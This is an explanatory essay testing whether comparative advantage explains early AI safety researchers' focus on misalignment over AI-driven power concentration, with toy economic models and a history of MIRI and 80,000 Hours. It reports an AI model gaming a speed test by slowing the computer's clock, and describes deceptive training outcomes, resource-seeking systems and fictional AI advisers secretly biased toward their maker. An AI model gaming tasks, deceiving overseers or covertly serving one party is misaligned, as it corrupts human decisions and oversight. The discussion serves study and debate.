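# Comparative advantage as a reason for AI safety researchers to focus on misalignment

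## What the argument says and what comparative advantage means

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its first researchers came mostly from mathematics, computer science and philosophy. They worried most that a powerful AI system would end up pursuing goals nobody wanted it to have, and much less that a small group of people would use AI to take power over everyone else. One defence of this imbalance uses the economic idea of comparative advantage. People with technical training give up a lot when they leave technical problems, while people trained in politics or law give up much less, so each group should do the work for which it gives up least.

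Even if that argument is good, the early researchers may have picked their problem for other reasons and thought of this one afterwards. Whatever their reasons, the choice may then have affected who joined them.

### Two ways AI could go wrong

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours to help people do good with their careers, gives an example in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. OpenAI's model o3 was asked to make a program run faster. Instead, it made the computer's clock run a thousand times slower, so that the program seemed a thousand times faster. Judging by the reasoning it wrote out, the model had some grasp that this was cheating.

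A slow clock is harmless, but the way it came about is worrying. Developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern AI system, so they watch what it does and adjust its internal numbers to reinforce behavior they like. As Todd points out, a system that always tells the truth and one that tells the truth only when it might get caught could earn the same reward in training. The difference may not matter much in a chatbot, but it could matter a great deal in a system far more capable than people that runs large parts of the economy, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources. Technical alignment research uses mathematical, conceptual and machine-learning work to try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

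Power concentration, in this debate, means a small group of people using AI to gain largely unchecked power over everyone else. Nobody has fully done this, so the clearest example is fictional. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a scenario in which an American company, Apex AI, builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. The US government fears China, so it merges all American AI development into one classified project under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger between Apex and a rival that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models run on Apex's architecture and have a hidden bias towards Apex. They forecast collapse and Chinese dominance if the merger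 fails, and the president's proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize the council outright but don't need to.

The Apex systems do what Apex wants. AI that obeys its makers more reliably would not have saved anyone here, and might have made things easier for the executives. Political and institutional work could help, including research, policy design, advocacy and organizing that address who controls AI and under what rules.

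The two problems overlap somewhat, though. The president and the council also use those systems, and from their perspective the AI is pursuing a goal they never intended. An alignment researcher's tools might be what someone needs to detect it.

### The argument, step by step

Nobody needs economics to see that a mathematician might prefer mathematics. Defenders of the early focus claim something stronger, which goes like this:

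1. Misalignment and power concentration both matter a great deal.
2. Compared with other people, technically trained researchers are relatively more productive on misalignment than on power concentration.
3. Other people can do the political and institutional work.
4. Moving a trained person to an unfamiliar field has a switching cost, meaning the output lost in the move.
5. So technically trained researchers should specialize in misalignment.

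The argument assumes that misalignment and power concentration both matter. Someone who thinks power concentration is a minor worry can ignore it for that reason, without comparing anyone's skills, so the argument is useful only to people who take both problems seriously. Many people now do. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts both loss of control over AI and the use of AI to concentrate power among its highest-ranking problems.

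In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) wrote that she still wasn't sure the two risks were roughly as important as each other. (Longtermists hold that helping future generations is a key moral priority.) Extinction is permanent, she reasoned, while the effects of most attempts to shape the far future fade. William MacAskill, Todd's co-founder, replied under her post that the human species survives in most scenarios where AI disempowers humanity. In his view, AI safety is about who guides the future, so the two problems are closely related. If he is right, it makes sense for researchers to choose between them based on skill. If Hutchinson's doubts are correct, the main reason to work on misalignment is its importance, and comparative advantage adds little.

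The claim about relative productivity is hard to check. It concerns a ratio, so being brilliant at alignment research does not establish it; the same person could also be brilliant at work against power concentration. It also depends on what that work involves. Some of the items 80,000 Hours lists seem suited to lawyers and policy people, such as contract terms between labs and governments, transparency mandates and whistleblower protections. Others are training AI systems to follow the law, auditing models for secret loyalties, and tightening security inside AI labs, which a machine-learning researcher could plausibly do about as well as anything on an alignment agenda.

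The weakest step is the claim that other people can do the political work, because it is easy to assume that people who can do it will. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in governments, the legal system, universities and civil society work on power concentration in general, but it knows of only a few dozen who work on AI-driven power concentration. A constitutional lawyer who has never thought about AI could in principle work on this problem, but for now she contributes little to it.

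There is little evidence on how much people lose by switching fields. Todd says it would make no sense for a great economist to become a biologist, since there is probably a way to apply economics to the problem instead. This is common sense and isn't based on any measurement. He then warns against ruling out dramatic career changes too quickly. He writes that 80,000 Hours has worked with lots of people who never thought they could do anything about AI or pandemics but eventually found fulfilling roles doing so.

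### Absolute and comparative advantage

A person has an absolute advantage in a task if she gets more of it done than someone else does in the same time. She has a comparative advantage if she gives up less other valuable work than someone else does to get the same amount done. That other work is her opportunity cost.

A reader's comment on the essay *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* quotes an example from Gregory Mankiw's introductory economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, while Kaitlyn, the girl next door, needs four, so James has the absolute advantage in mowing. But he could earn $30,000 in those two hours by filming a commercial, while Kaitlyn could earn $50 in four hours at McDonald's. Kaitlyn has the comparative advantage in mowing because she gives up less money to do it.

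Here is an invented example closer to the subject, with made-up numbers. In one year, each person can produce one of the following:

| | Alignment work | Power work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 10 units | 4 units |
| Political scientist | 1 unit | 3 units |

"Power work" is short for work against power concentration. The technical researcher is better than the political scientist at both alignment work and power work. But she gives up 2.5 units of alignment work (10 ÷ 4) for each unit of power work, while he gives up only a third of a unit (1 ÷ 3). For each unit of alignment work, she gives up 0.4 units of power work and he gives up 3. So she has a comparative advantage in alignment, and he has one in power work even though she is better at it. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* makes the same point with apples and oranges, where the less productive grower still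 produces one of the two fruits at a lower opportunity cost.

Dividing the work this way produces more alignment work without reducing power work. Suppose both people split their year evenly between the two problems. Together they produce 5.5 units of alignment work and 3.5 of power work. Now suppose the political scientist does only power work, while the researcher spends seven-eighths of her year on alignment and still spends the other eighth on power work. Power work stays at 3.5 units, and alignment work rises to 8.75.

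Comparative advantage depends on the demand for labour as well as the supply, though people often take it to mean "do what you're best at". *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* describes job candidates who say, roughly, that they should stay in their jobs because they are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database and no charity needs that skill. They overlook that the world may need an average graphic designer at one organization more than it needs the best database optimiser at another. The argument that mathematicians should work on alignment because they are good at it also leaves out demand.

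*Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a second example with two imaginary people. Carlie can do 2 units of good in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave can do 1 or 4. If there is no limit to how much outreach is useful, both should do outreach, for a total of 11, and they don't need to coordinate.

Now suppose a second person in the same role adds nothing. Putting Carlie in outreach and Dave in research produces a total of 8, while the reverse produces 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie is and worse at it than he is at outreach.

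Now suppose Dave will do outreach whatever happens. Carlie would add nothing there, so she should do research and produce 2. Her skills are the same, and only Dave's plans have changed.

(There is a wrinkle in the vocabulary. 80,000 Hours calls research Dave's comparative advantage, by which it means the job where he does most good once people coordinate. By the textbook measure it would be Carlie's, because a unit of research costs her 3.5 units of outreach and costs Dave 4. The two measures come apart because each person has to fill a whole post. Anyone who says "comparative advantage" in a career discussion could mean either.)

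80,000 Hours suggests considering comparative advantage when three conditions hold: each extra worker in a role adds less than the last, or the roles depend on each other; people in the group respond to one another's choices; and the group's skills fit its needs badly. When these don't hold, it advises doing whatever has the highest marginal value, meaning the good that one more unit of work does given what others already do.

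### How many researchers should switch?

In practice a second worker is rarely worthless. She is usually just worth less than the first. A smoother version of the invented example can handle that. Call the total alignment work *A* and the total power work *P*, and let the value of everything together be

*V* = ln(*A*) + ln(*P*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69. Going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200, so the early units on either problem count for the most.

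There are ten technical researchers. There are also *n* political scientists, all of them on power work. If *x* of the ten researchers move to power work, then

*A* = 10(10 − *x*) and *P* = 3*n* + 4*x*

Moving people is worthwhile until the last bit of researcher time adds exactly as much value to power work as it takes away from alignment work. That happens where the derivative of *V* with respect to *x* is zero:

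−1/(10 − *x*) + 4/(3*n* + 4*x*) = 0

Rearranging gives 4(10 − *x*) = 3*n* + 4*x*, and so

*x* = 5 − 3*n*/8

| Political scientists (*n*) | Researchers who should move (*x*) | Alignment units | Power units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.625 | 53.75 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 87.5 | 35 |
| 14 | 0 | 100 | 42 |

A fraction represents part of one person's year. If only whole people can move, the best number is five in the first row and one in the second. With fourteen political scientists, the formula gives a negative number, so nobody should move.

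The researchers have the same skills in every row. They are 2.5 times as productive on alignment as on power work, and they have a comparative advantage in alignment. Yet the share who should move to power work ranges from none to nearly half. The case for full specialization depends on other people doing enough of the power work.

Full specialization, with all ten staying put, is a serious mistake when the other side is nearly empty but does little harm once that side has a reasonable staff. Because ln(*A*) + ln(*P*) equals ln(*A* × *P*), comparing products is enough to show this. With one political scientist, staying put gives 100 × 3 = 300, against about 1,156 for the best split. With ten, it gives 3,000 against about 3,063, a difference of 2%.

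This result depends partly on the choice of a logarithm, which makes the harsh assumption that zero power work is infinitely bad. 80,000 Hours uses square roots for one of the models in its appendix. With √*A* + √*P* in place of the logarithms, about 2.3 of the ten should move when there is one political scientist, and nobody should once there are six. Other changes also reduce the number who should move. If switching halves what a mover produces, from 4 units of power work to 2, the number falls from 4.6 to 4.25 with one political scientist, and reaches zero with seven. If misalignment deserves three times the weight, so that *V* = 3 ln(*A*) + ln(*P*), about 1.9 should move when there is one political scientist.

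Full specialization is right if value is the plain sum *A* + *P*, with no diminishing returns. All ten should then stay on alignment even if the world has no political scientists, because 10 is more than 4. This matches the Carlie and Dave example with unlimited outreach. 80,000 Hours also suggests, though it is unsure, that comparative advantage may matter less in a large population than in a small team, because in a large population one more worker barely changes the value of the next. A field of a few dozen people is closer to the small team.

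### Three decisions that need separate answers

People use the argument to answer three questions: what one trained person should do now, how an existing group should divide its work, and whom a growing field should recruit. The same numbers can lead to a different answer for each.

Suppose ten technical researchers are on alignment, one political scientist is on power work, and an eleventh technical researcher is choosing between them. If she joins the ten, alignment work goes from 100 units to 110, which adds 0.095 to total value. If she does power work, it goes from 3 units to 7, which adds 0.85, about nine times as much. If there were fourteen political scientists instead of one, she would add 0.095 in alignment and 0.091 in power work, so alignment would be slightly better. She can make this choice without knowing the ideal division of labour, but she needs to know what everybody else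 is doing. Most people don't know that, so *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* recommends applying for the job and letting the hiring manager, who can see the other candidates, make the comparison.

It also matters who would have taken the job otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* explains that a person who fills a post another member of the community would have filled frees that member to do something else, which also has value. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* goes further and argues that people should put personal fit first, even if it means working on a cause they don't consider a top priority. This makes sense as a trade in which an alignment enthusiast with a gift for politics works on the politics, and a worried political theorist with a gift for mathematics works on alignment. But if only one of them switches, the cause that person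 left gets no one in return.

Members of a group need to coordinate their choices. If each of the ten researchers looks at the lone political scientist, calculates the effect of adding one worker, and decides to move, nobody is left on alignment. The answer of 4.6 applies to the ten as a group, and they can only reach it by talking to each other or by moving one at a time and watching what happens. Real researchers also differ, so a group can choose as its movers the people who lose least by moving, such as a philosopher who already reads political theory. The fact that most members should stay with alignment doesn't mean that all of them should.

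Recruitment mostly avoids the switching cost, because a recruit may already have political training or may have no specialized training at all. In the earlier example of ten researchers on alignment and one political scientist, a second political scientist raises power work from 3 units to 6 and adds 0.69, while an eleventh alignment researcher adds 0.095. A technical recruit who agreed to do power work would add 0.85, more than the political scientist, because of her absolute advantage. But if the field can attract two political scientists with the effort needed to attract one such technical recruit, the two together add 1.10. So a field that keeps its own mathematicians on alignment, on the grounds that others can do the political work, has a strong reason to recruit those others.

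Its existing members won't supply them without deliberate effort. In the same careers article, 80,000 Hours said it had the impression that skills in software engineering, mathematics and philosophy were relatively common in the effective altruism community, and skills in the arts and humanities relatively uncommon. That community, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can, overlaps heavily with AI safety. The more common a skill is in a group, the harder it is for the next person to have a comparative advantage in it. For a recruit who is still a student, the 10 and the 4 can still change, because they depend partly on the training she gets.

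## Before 2015: why the first researchers chose a technical problem

Before 2015, two small institutions did much of the work on AI safety. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. If comparative advantage explains why the field focused on misalignment, we should find some sign of it in the reasons researchers at these institutions gave for their work.

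### The people and their training

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety back to philosophers, naming Nick Bostrom, who ran FHI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute. The label fits Bostrom, but Yudkowsky is harder to classify because he taught himself. He attended neither high school nor college, according to Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute consisted only of him from 2000 to 2004.

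The argument that researchers should not waste their training fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he had no formal training. He also chose to work on AI before he thought it was dangerous. The institute's original aim was to build a mind smarter than any human, and he assumed that such a mind would also be more moral. After looking into this, he decided he had been completely wrong and set out to design what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treated this as a matter of design features and cognitive architecture. In this account, he took up safety because he saw a danger in his own project, not because he compared his skills with anyone else's.

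At the start of his career, he considered one alternative, making humans more intelligent. He chose AI mainly because he didn't expect useful enhancement techniques to arrive in time to affect it. He added that he might switch jobs if an easier and safer route to enhancement turned up. His reasoning rested on a forecast about two technologies, so it would have applied equally to a biologist.

Yudkowsky's colleagues were a mixed group. He wrote an introduction to the subject with Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Steven Kaas, Tom McCabe and Rolf Nelson. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues for taking AI risk seriously and suggests some strategies. Robin Hanson, an economist who was a research associate at FHI, had social science training, but the book based on his long debate with Yudkowsky is largely about how abruptly AI might overtake people.

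Education and temperament could still have influenced the choice of a technical problem without anyone citing them as a reason. In *Rationality Considering the End of the World*, an abstract for an FHI conference, Yudkowsky compared global risks to landing a spaceship on the Moon and suggested that humanity's basic requirement might be to stay in a "scientific/engineering frame". Someone who thinks this way will tend to notice the engineering problem first.

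### Strategies for everyone, a majority or a small group

Yudkowsky made his fullest early argument for technical work in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He called the chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their old links to it, so it is a fair guide to the reasoning of the time.

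He sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to go along with them:

- A unanimous strategy needs everybody. One defector or a small group can defeat it catastrophically.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the countries in the United Nations.
- A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a specific task done.

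Yudkowsky dismisses unanimous strategies as unworkable. He thinks majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they take decades, a good deal of luck, and more than one person's whole life. He usually finds local strategies the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but it is much easier than bringing about global political change.

In his view, the kind of strategy that can work for AI depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. A majoritarian strategy could succeed if the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. Researchers would copy each other's successes, and legislation could help by requiring public reports on how they planned to keep their systems Friendly, or by penalizing those whose systems caused harm.

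Yudkowsky expected a first-mover effect, in which the outcome for everyone depends on whichever AI first crosses some threshold of ability. In one of his illustrations, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival and has working nanotechnology six hours before it, which is enough time to disable the rival's research. If the first AI over the threshold is hostile, it can wipe out humanity, and if it is Friendly, it can stop hostile ones from appearing. In that case, somebody has to get Friendly AI right once, on the first try, and laws that most researchers obey are not much help.

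This argument is about how many people a plan needs. The definition of a local strategy includes talent, but only as something the project has to gather. A lawyer who accepted the argument would have no special reason to work on law, and might do better to raise money for the mathematicians.

It also conflicts with an assumption in the invented example of the ten technical researchers. The logarithm there made the first units of political work the most valuable ones. Yudkowsky's picture is closer to a threshold, where a movement achieves almost nothing until it wins. If all ten researchers switched, they would produce 40 units of power work. If politics doesn't budge until a movement has produced 1,000 units, those 40 are worth nothing, and so are the lone political scientist's 3. Nobody in a group that small should do politics, whatever their relative skills. (Local strategies have a threshold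 too, but Yudkowsky thought a small group could reach it.)

He was open about the uncertainty, calling sharp jumps in intelligence his "current opinion". He argued that preparing for them would do no harm if they never came, just as a bridge built for trucks will also hold cars. If AI improved slowly, he thought, it should be possible to switch to a majoritarian strategy later. This seems right about the engineering but is much less convincing about the politics, because by his own account a political movement needs decades. People who wait to see whether the jump happens may start their movement too late.

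### MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013

According to MIRI, outreach took up most of the institute's effort from 2006 until early 2013, even though the 2008 chapter pointed toward technical research. This outreach included an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and it gave the institute about seven years' practice at building a movement. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an online series on strategy, listed other options, including forming a Friendly AI team, studying how to confine an AI, and speeding up some technologies relative to others.

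In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It decided on this change after dozens of hours of planning between January and March 2013, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. Its rationality training had already moved to a separate organization, and Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit.

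MIRI said it was cutting outreach because it wasn't clear that more outreach had high marginal value, and because other groups were now doing it. FHI and a new centre at Cambridge University had the prestige of elite universities, which MIRI could not match. This comes close to a proper comparative advantage argument, since it depends on what others can do and how well. But the advantage was university prestige rather than mathematical training.

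MIRI also had to explain why mathematics should take priority over strategic research, by which it meant work on how technologies will evolve and which interventions look most promising. It wrote that it had "a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research" because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory and MIRI had become a hub for the work through activities such as hosting workshops. Strictly speaking, that is evidence of absolute advantage, because it leaves out how good the same people were at strategic research.

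MIRI's next reason was that strategic research was hard to buy. Very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. But MIRI's own staff were among those few people, which would normally be a reason for them to keep doing it. MIRI partly acted on this. Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategic research, and Yudkowsky spent most of January to March on it.

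The remaining reason was that mathematical problems could attract outside researchers more easily than strategic questions could. Many academics reject the assumptions behind strategic research on AI, but a mathematician can get interested in a precisely stated problem without caring whether it matters to the world. MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of it going online. The same reasoning led MIRI to prefer mathematical problems to philosophical ones. Workshops also cost only about $5,000 each, and the first, held in November 2012 with four participants, had produced a new probabilistic logic. These are in a sense arguments about skill, but about the skill of outsiders whose help MIRI hoped to attract.

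The leaders' private reasons differed. On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met three people from the effective altruism community to discuss the organization's plans. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that civilization wasn't handling the problem and he didn't expect that to change, so MIRI should handle it.

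Muehlhauser thought nobody else would make technical progress, while other groups had taken over the strategy work and community building that MIRI once did. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to solve the technical problems. Universities were more receptive to technical work, and it attracted smarter people, whom he then hoped to interest in strategy. He was already recruiting workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

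Yudkowsky's reason was that the problem was neglected, and a later exchange shows how much this mattered to him. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the visitors, said people had a lot of incentive to solve part of the problem of specifying an AI's goals before AI became superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years. His point was about the marginal value of working on the problem, but work on AI-enabled power concentration was neglected too, so neglect alone can't explain why the first researchers chose the technical problem instead.

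Steinhardt also questioned the skill argument. He said that people have different relevant skills, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for this. He added that technical work and outreach could partly replace each other. If AI developers agree to build safety in from the start, less technical research is needed, but persuading them takes much more outreach. If he was right, MIRI had to consider how persuadable developers were in order to decide how much mathematics was needed.

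MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued this approach. MIRI would leave most outreach to FHI, the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute (a new non-profit), Stuart Russell at Berkeley and others. It would leave most strategic research to FHI, and to the other two institutes "if they hire researchers", which implies that some of the work might not get done.

### One machine, one principal

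This turn produced *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a technical research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, usually dated to 2015. It starts from a single AI system and a single principal, the person or body the system acts for. This leaves out most of what makes AI a political problem, because with one principal nobody disagrees about what the AI should do or tries to take control of it from anyone else.

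A problem that MIRI was already working on shows why a mathematician might still begin with the technical problem. Suppose a program rewrites its own code, but only when it can prove that the new version will behave well. The new version will also act on what it can prove, so the old version must be able to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove the general statement that whatever it proves is true. So the program cannot fully verify a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This problem is already hard with one machine and one goal, and adding a second principal with different wishes would not make it easier.

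Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who was a graduate student in the early 2010s, explains the choice of a technical problem in his 2021 post *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*. He writes that a good graduate education in mathematics teaches people to approach something confusing through the simplest non-trivial example, and that one agent with one principal is a simple starting point. He also notes that MIRI needed precise research objectives at the time to establish itself as a research institute after years of movement building.

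Critch is one participant looking back six years later, but statements from the period give his account some support. *What just happened?*, a later critical history of alignment research, quotes Soares describing MIRI's approach in 2015. His guiding question was what the researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". In the part of the agenda's introduction that appears in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein also defend their choice of problems by saying that useful theoretical research on them can begin now.

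Yudkowsky had similarly set aside part of the question of whose values AI should serve, for technical reasons. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a target for a Friendly AI, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In the October 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said this target was already off to the side because it was too difficult to do right now.

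The motive of starting with the simplest case comes closest, in this period, to linking researchers' training to their neglect of power, but it isn't a comparative advantage argument. A mathematician who starts with one principal is simplifying a hard problem, as she was trained to do. She sets aside the difficult politics, which she may or may not come back to, but she hasn't compared her output in alignment with her output in politics.

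### Keeping quiet about whose values

Critch's other explanation is that, for a time, influential people in the rationality community deliberately avoided discussing what happens when many parties build and use powerful AI. This was the online community around Yudkowsky's writing, and it overlapped heavily with early AI safety. They feared that such talk would make businesses and heads of state worry about whose values AI would serve, and that this worry could lead to ideological or even military conflict between them. Critch says he sometimes kept quiet for the same reason.

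He describes his own conduct firsthand, but he mostly offers his impression of other people's motives. His one piece of corroboration is a remark that Yudkowsky had recently made in a semi-private group and let him publish. Yudkowsky wrote that before Elon Musk became involved in AI, there had been a vague sense of common purpose, which he had to defend every time somebody "sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'". Yudkowsky thought it might have grown stronger with more time.

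Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's mathematics in 2012 and 2013, read the remark differently in his reply to Critch. He argued that Yudkowsky was complaining about Musk trying to change who holds power, and that this was different from thinking about how conflicts play out, which alignment researchers had always done plenty of. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) gives this reading some support. It includes "Racing to the Precipice" by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, a model of competing teams that cut corners on safety in order to finish first. Its publication suggests that researchers were willing to discuss competition, even if they avoided the question of which particular people should end up in charge.

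Even this narrower motive is unrelated to a lack of political skill. If talking about control of AI might start a fight over it, a persuasive political scientist has more reason to stay quiet than a clumsy mathematician, because she is more likely to start one. In the invented example, her 3 units of power work might have been negative. Critch also had a less strategic reason. When he raised the risk of extinction in graduate school, other students would ask who got to decide how safe AI should be, and the conversation would get sidetracked. He says this made him resistant to such questions until about 2015. The community's norms against arguing about politics may have had a similar effect.

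### What people said then and what they say now

In 2013, MIRI explicitly named comparative advantage as one of several reasons for choosing mathematics over strategic research. It did not use comparative advantage to choose misalignment over power concentration, since neither the 2008 chapter nor the 2013 plan treats power concentration as a serious alternative use of its researchers' time.

People occasionally compared technical work with politics. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2013 strategy, one participant mentioned proposals to push for AI regulation and added, in half a sentence, that MIRI's comparative advantage was probably more on the technical side. The person who replied said he would be happy to see MIRI try pushing for regulation. Others may well have made the same comparison without publishing it.

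The rest of the modern argument is hard to find before 2015. Switching costs, for example, would have counted against MIRI's decision to move to mathematics after years of outreach. MIRI did say that others would take over the outreach, but it meant publicity about the risks of AI, not the job of preventing a company or a government from using obedient AI to take power. The claim that early researchers left power concentration to people better suited to it is therefore mostly a later reconstruction, which uses MIRI's own phrase to describe a choice MIRI hadn't made.

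## 2015 to 2018: the explicit case for putting technical people on technical work

Around 2015, people in the field began openly comparing technical work with political work, which MIRI had hardly done in its plans. Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's mathematics, asked how far more of one kind of work could make up for less of the other. Career advisers asked where one more person would do the most good.

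### How good the technical solution has to be

Paul Christiano's undated essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* is part of his AI control blog, which he wrote in the mid-2010s with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. He defines a technical solution as a way to build AI systems that are both efficient and safe, and a social solution as any arrangement that keeps people from using unsafe systems when those would work better or cost less.

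He gives each property a rough measure. Efficiency compares a system's cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task, so a system that costs ten times as much is 10% efficient. Safety is the share of a system's output that its user can expect to keep. The rest goes to other ends, such as a goal that the system pursues because it is useful for the task, but that the user never wanted for its own sake.

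In his simple model, output rises in proportion to efficiency, so what a user gets is

return = efficiency × safety

Suppose a perfectly safe system is 90% efficient. It returns 0.9. A rival system is fully efficient but diverts a fifth of its output to its own ends, so it returns 0.8, and even a selfish user picks the safe one. Now suppose the safe system is only 10% efficient. It returns 0.1 and the rival still returns 0.8. The selfish user takes the rival, and a fifth of everything it produces goes to goals nobody chose. (Christiano adds that some users might choose the unsafe system for other reasons, because they share its goals or because someone who does is paying them.)

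The bigger worry is compounding. Resources invested in unsafe systems grow faster, so their share of the world grows too. Christiano says that a tenfold productivity boost in today's world would multiply proportional influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. He doesn't show his working, but a short calculation gives about the same figures. Let everybody else's wealth grow at a continuous rate *g*, and let the unsafe investors' wealth grow at 10*g*. The ratio between the two then grows at 9*g* a year, and over ten years it multiplies by

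e^(9*g* × 10) = e^(90*g*)

If *g* is 3.8%, roughly the growth rate of the world economy, the gap is about 34% a year and the ratio multiplies by 30 over ten years. If *g* is 7.7%, a plausible return on capital, the gap is about 70% a year and the ratio multiplies by 1,000. These cases match Christiano's two comparisons, with average growth and with returns on other investments. Unsafe investors who started with 0.1% of the world's wealth would have 3% after ten years in the first case and half in the second.

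The same calculation shows why a small gap is so much easier to live with:

| Efficiency of safe systems | Productivity advantage of unsafe systems | Growth of unsafe influence in ten years | Penalty that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 times | 1.04 to 1.09 times | 10% of output |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 to 2.2 times | 50% of output |
| 10% | 10 times | 30 to 1,000 times | 90% of output |

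The range of 30 to 1,000 is Christiano's. The rest extends his model, and he warns against getting too attached to conclusions that depend on it. Still, the pattern fits what he says about politics. With a 10% gap, engineers' preference for projects that help people might be enough, because it puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. Regulation would need to add only a slight cost, perhaps only in the places with the most efficient AI. With a tenfold gap, governments would have to stop people everywhere from using something enormously profitable. Christiano compares this to nuclear disarmament and would be surprised if it worked.

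So he tells technical researchers to aim for high efficiency. Going from 10% to 90% is worth more than going from 1% to 10%, and going from 90% to 100% adds little, because society can probably cope with 90% efficiency but probably can't cope with 10%.

This is a good argument for doing ambitious technical research, but not for the claim that everyone who can do such research should. Christiano concludes that progress on both technical and social solutions is valuable. He rejects the view that social solutions are so robust that a mediocre technical solution will do, and the view that technical work will either solve everything or fail completely, which would leave political work with nothing to add. Even if a technical solution is 90% efficient, someone still has to make up the remaining 10%. Christiano never compares people's skills, so the essay doesn't give a particular mathematician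 grounds for choosing between technical and social solutions.

His "social" work is also narrower than work against power concentration. He defines a safe system as one that does what its users would want. He writes that systems that are both efficient and safe would address the most serious concerns about AI risk, however badly society coordinates. The fictional Apex AI's systems would be both efficient and safe from Apex's own point of view.

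One of his possible social solutions is a single safety-conscious project that keeps a large lead over its rivals. In a postscript he considers AI progress so fast that its first developers take over the world before anyone catches up. He calls this "an easy social solution", though he thinks such speed is unlikely and doubts whether a takeover would be desirable. Such a takeover is the disaster that people worried about power concentration want to prevent.

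### What career advisers recommended

Meanwhile, technical work was becoming easier to join. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, such as how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects. Christiano was one of the six authors, and most of the others worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. A machine-learning student could start on one of these problems without first learning the logic used in MIRI's research, so she could switch to safety work with little retraining.

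80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* announced a new guide to the risks from AI in April 2016. It described work on the risks as mostly neglected, with total research funding well under $10 million a year. The guide, by Robert Wiblin, opens with a newspaper editor's remark that the problem is "worthy of the next generation's best mathematical talent". In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy also hoped to get more people working on the risks, particularly those with strong technical backgrounds. But it wanted them to think through how to reduce the risks, which could include strategy as well as mathematics.

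The main economic idea in this advice was the talent gap. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* said that a cause is short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than a donation the size of her salary. AI safety research seemed to fit this definition. FHI and the Cambridge centre had recently raised large grants and might not find enough good researchers to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. The article said higher salaries wouldn't help much because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

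This was a strong reason for a mathematician to do the research herself instead of earning money to donate. It was a much weaker reason to choose alignment over politics, because a talent gap compares a worker with her salary and not with the same worker in another cause. The article also names foreign policy and better government among the areas that needed people more than money and that the effective altruism community had overlooked. A philanthropist can't easily buy better relations between America and China, it notes, but a young person could build up expertise and work on them. If talent gaps were all that mattered, she could have gone either way. (In 2019 80,000 Hours added a warning that the term had caused confusion and that it was more useful to name the specific skills a problem needed.)

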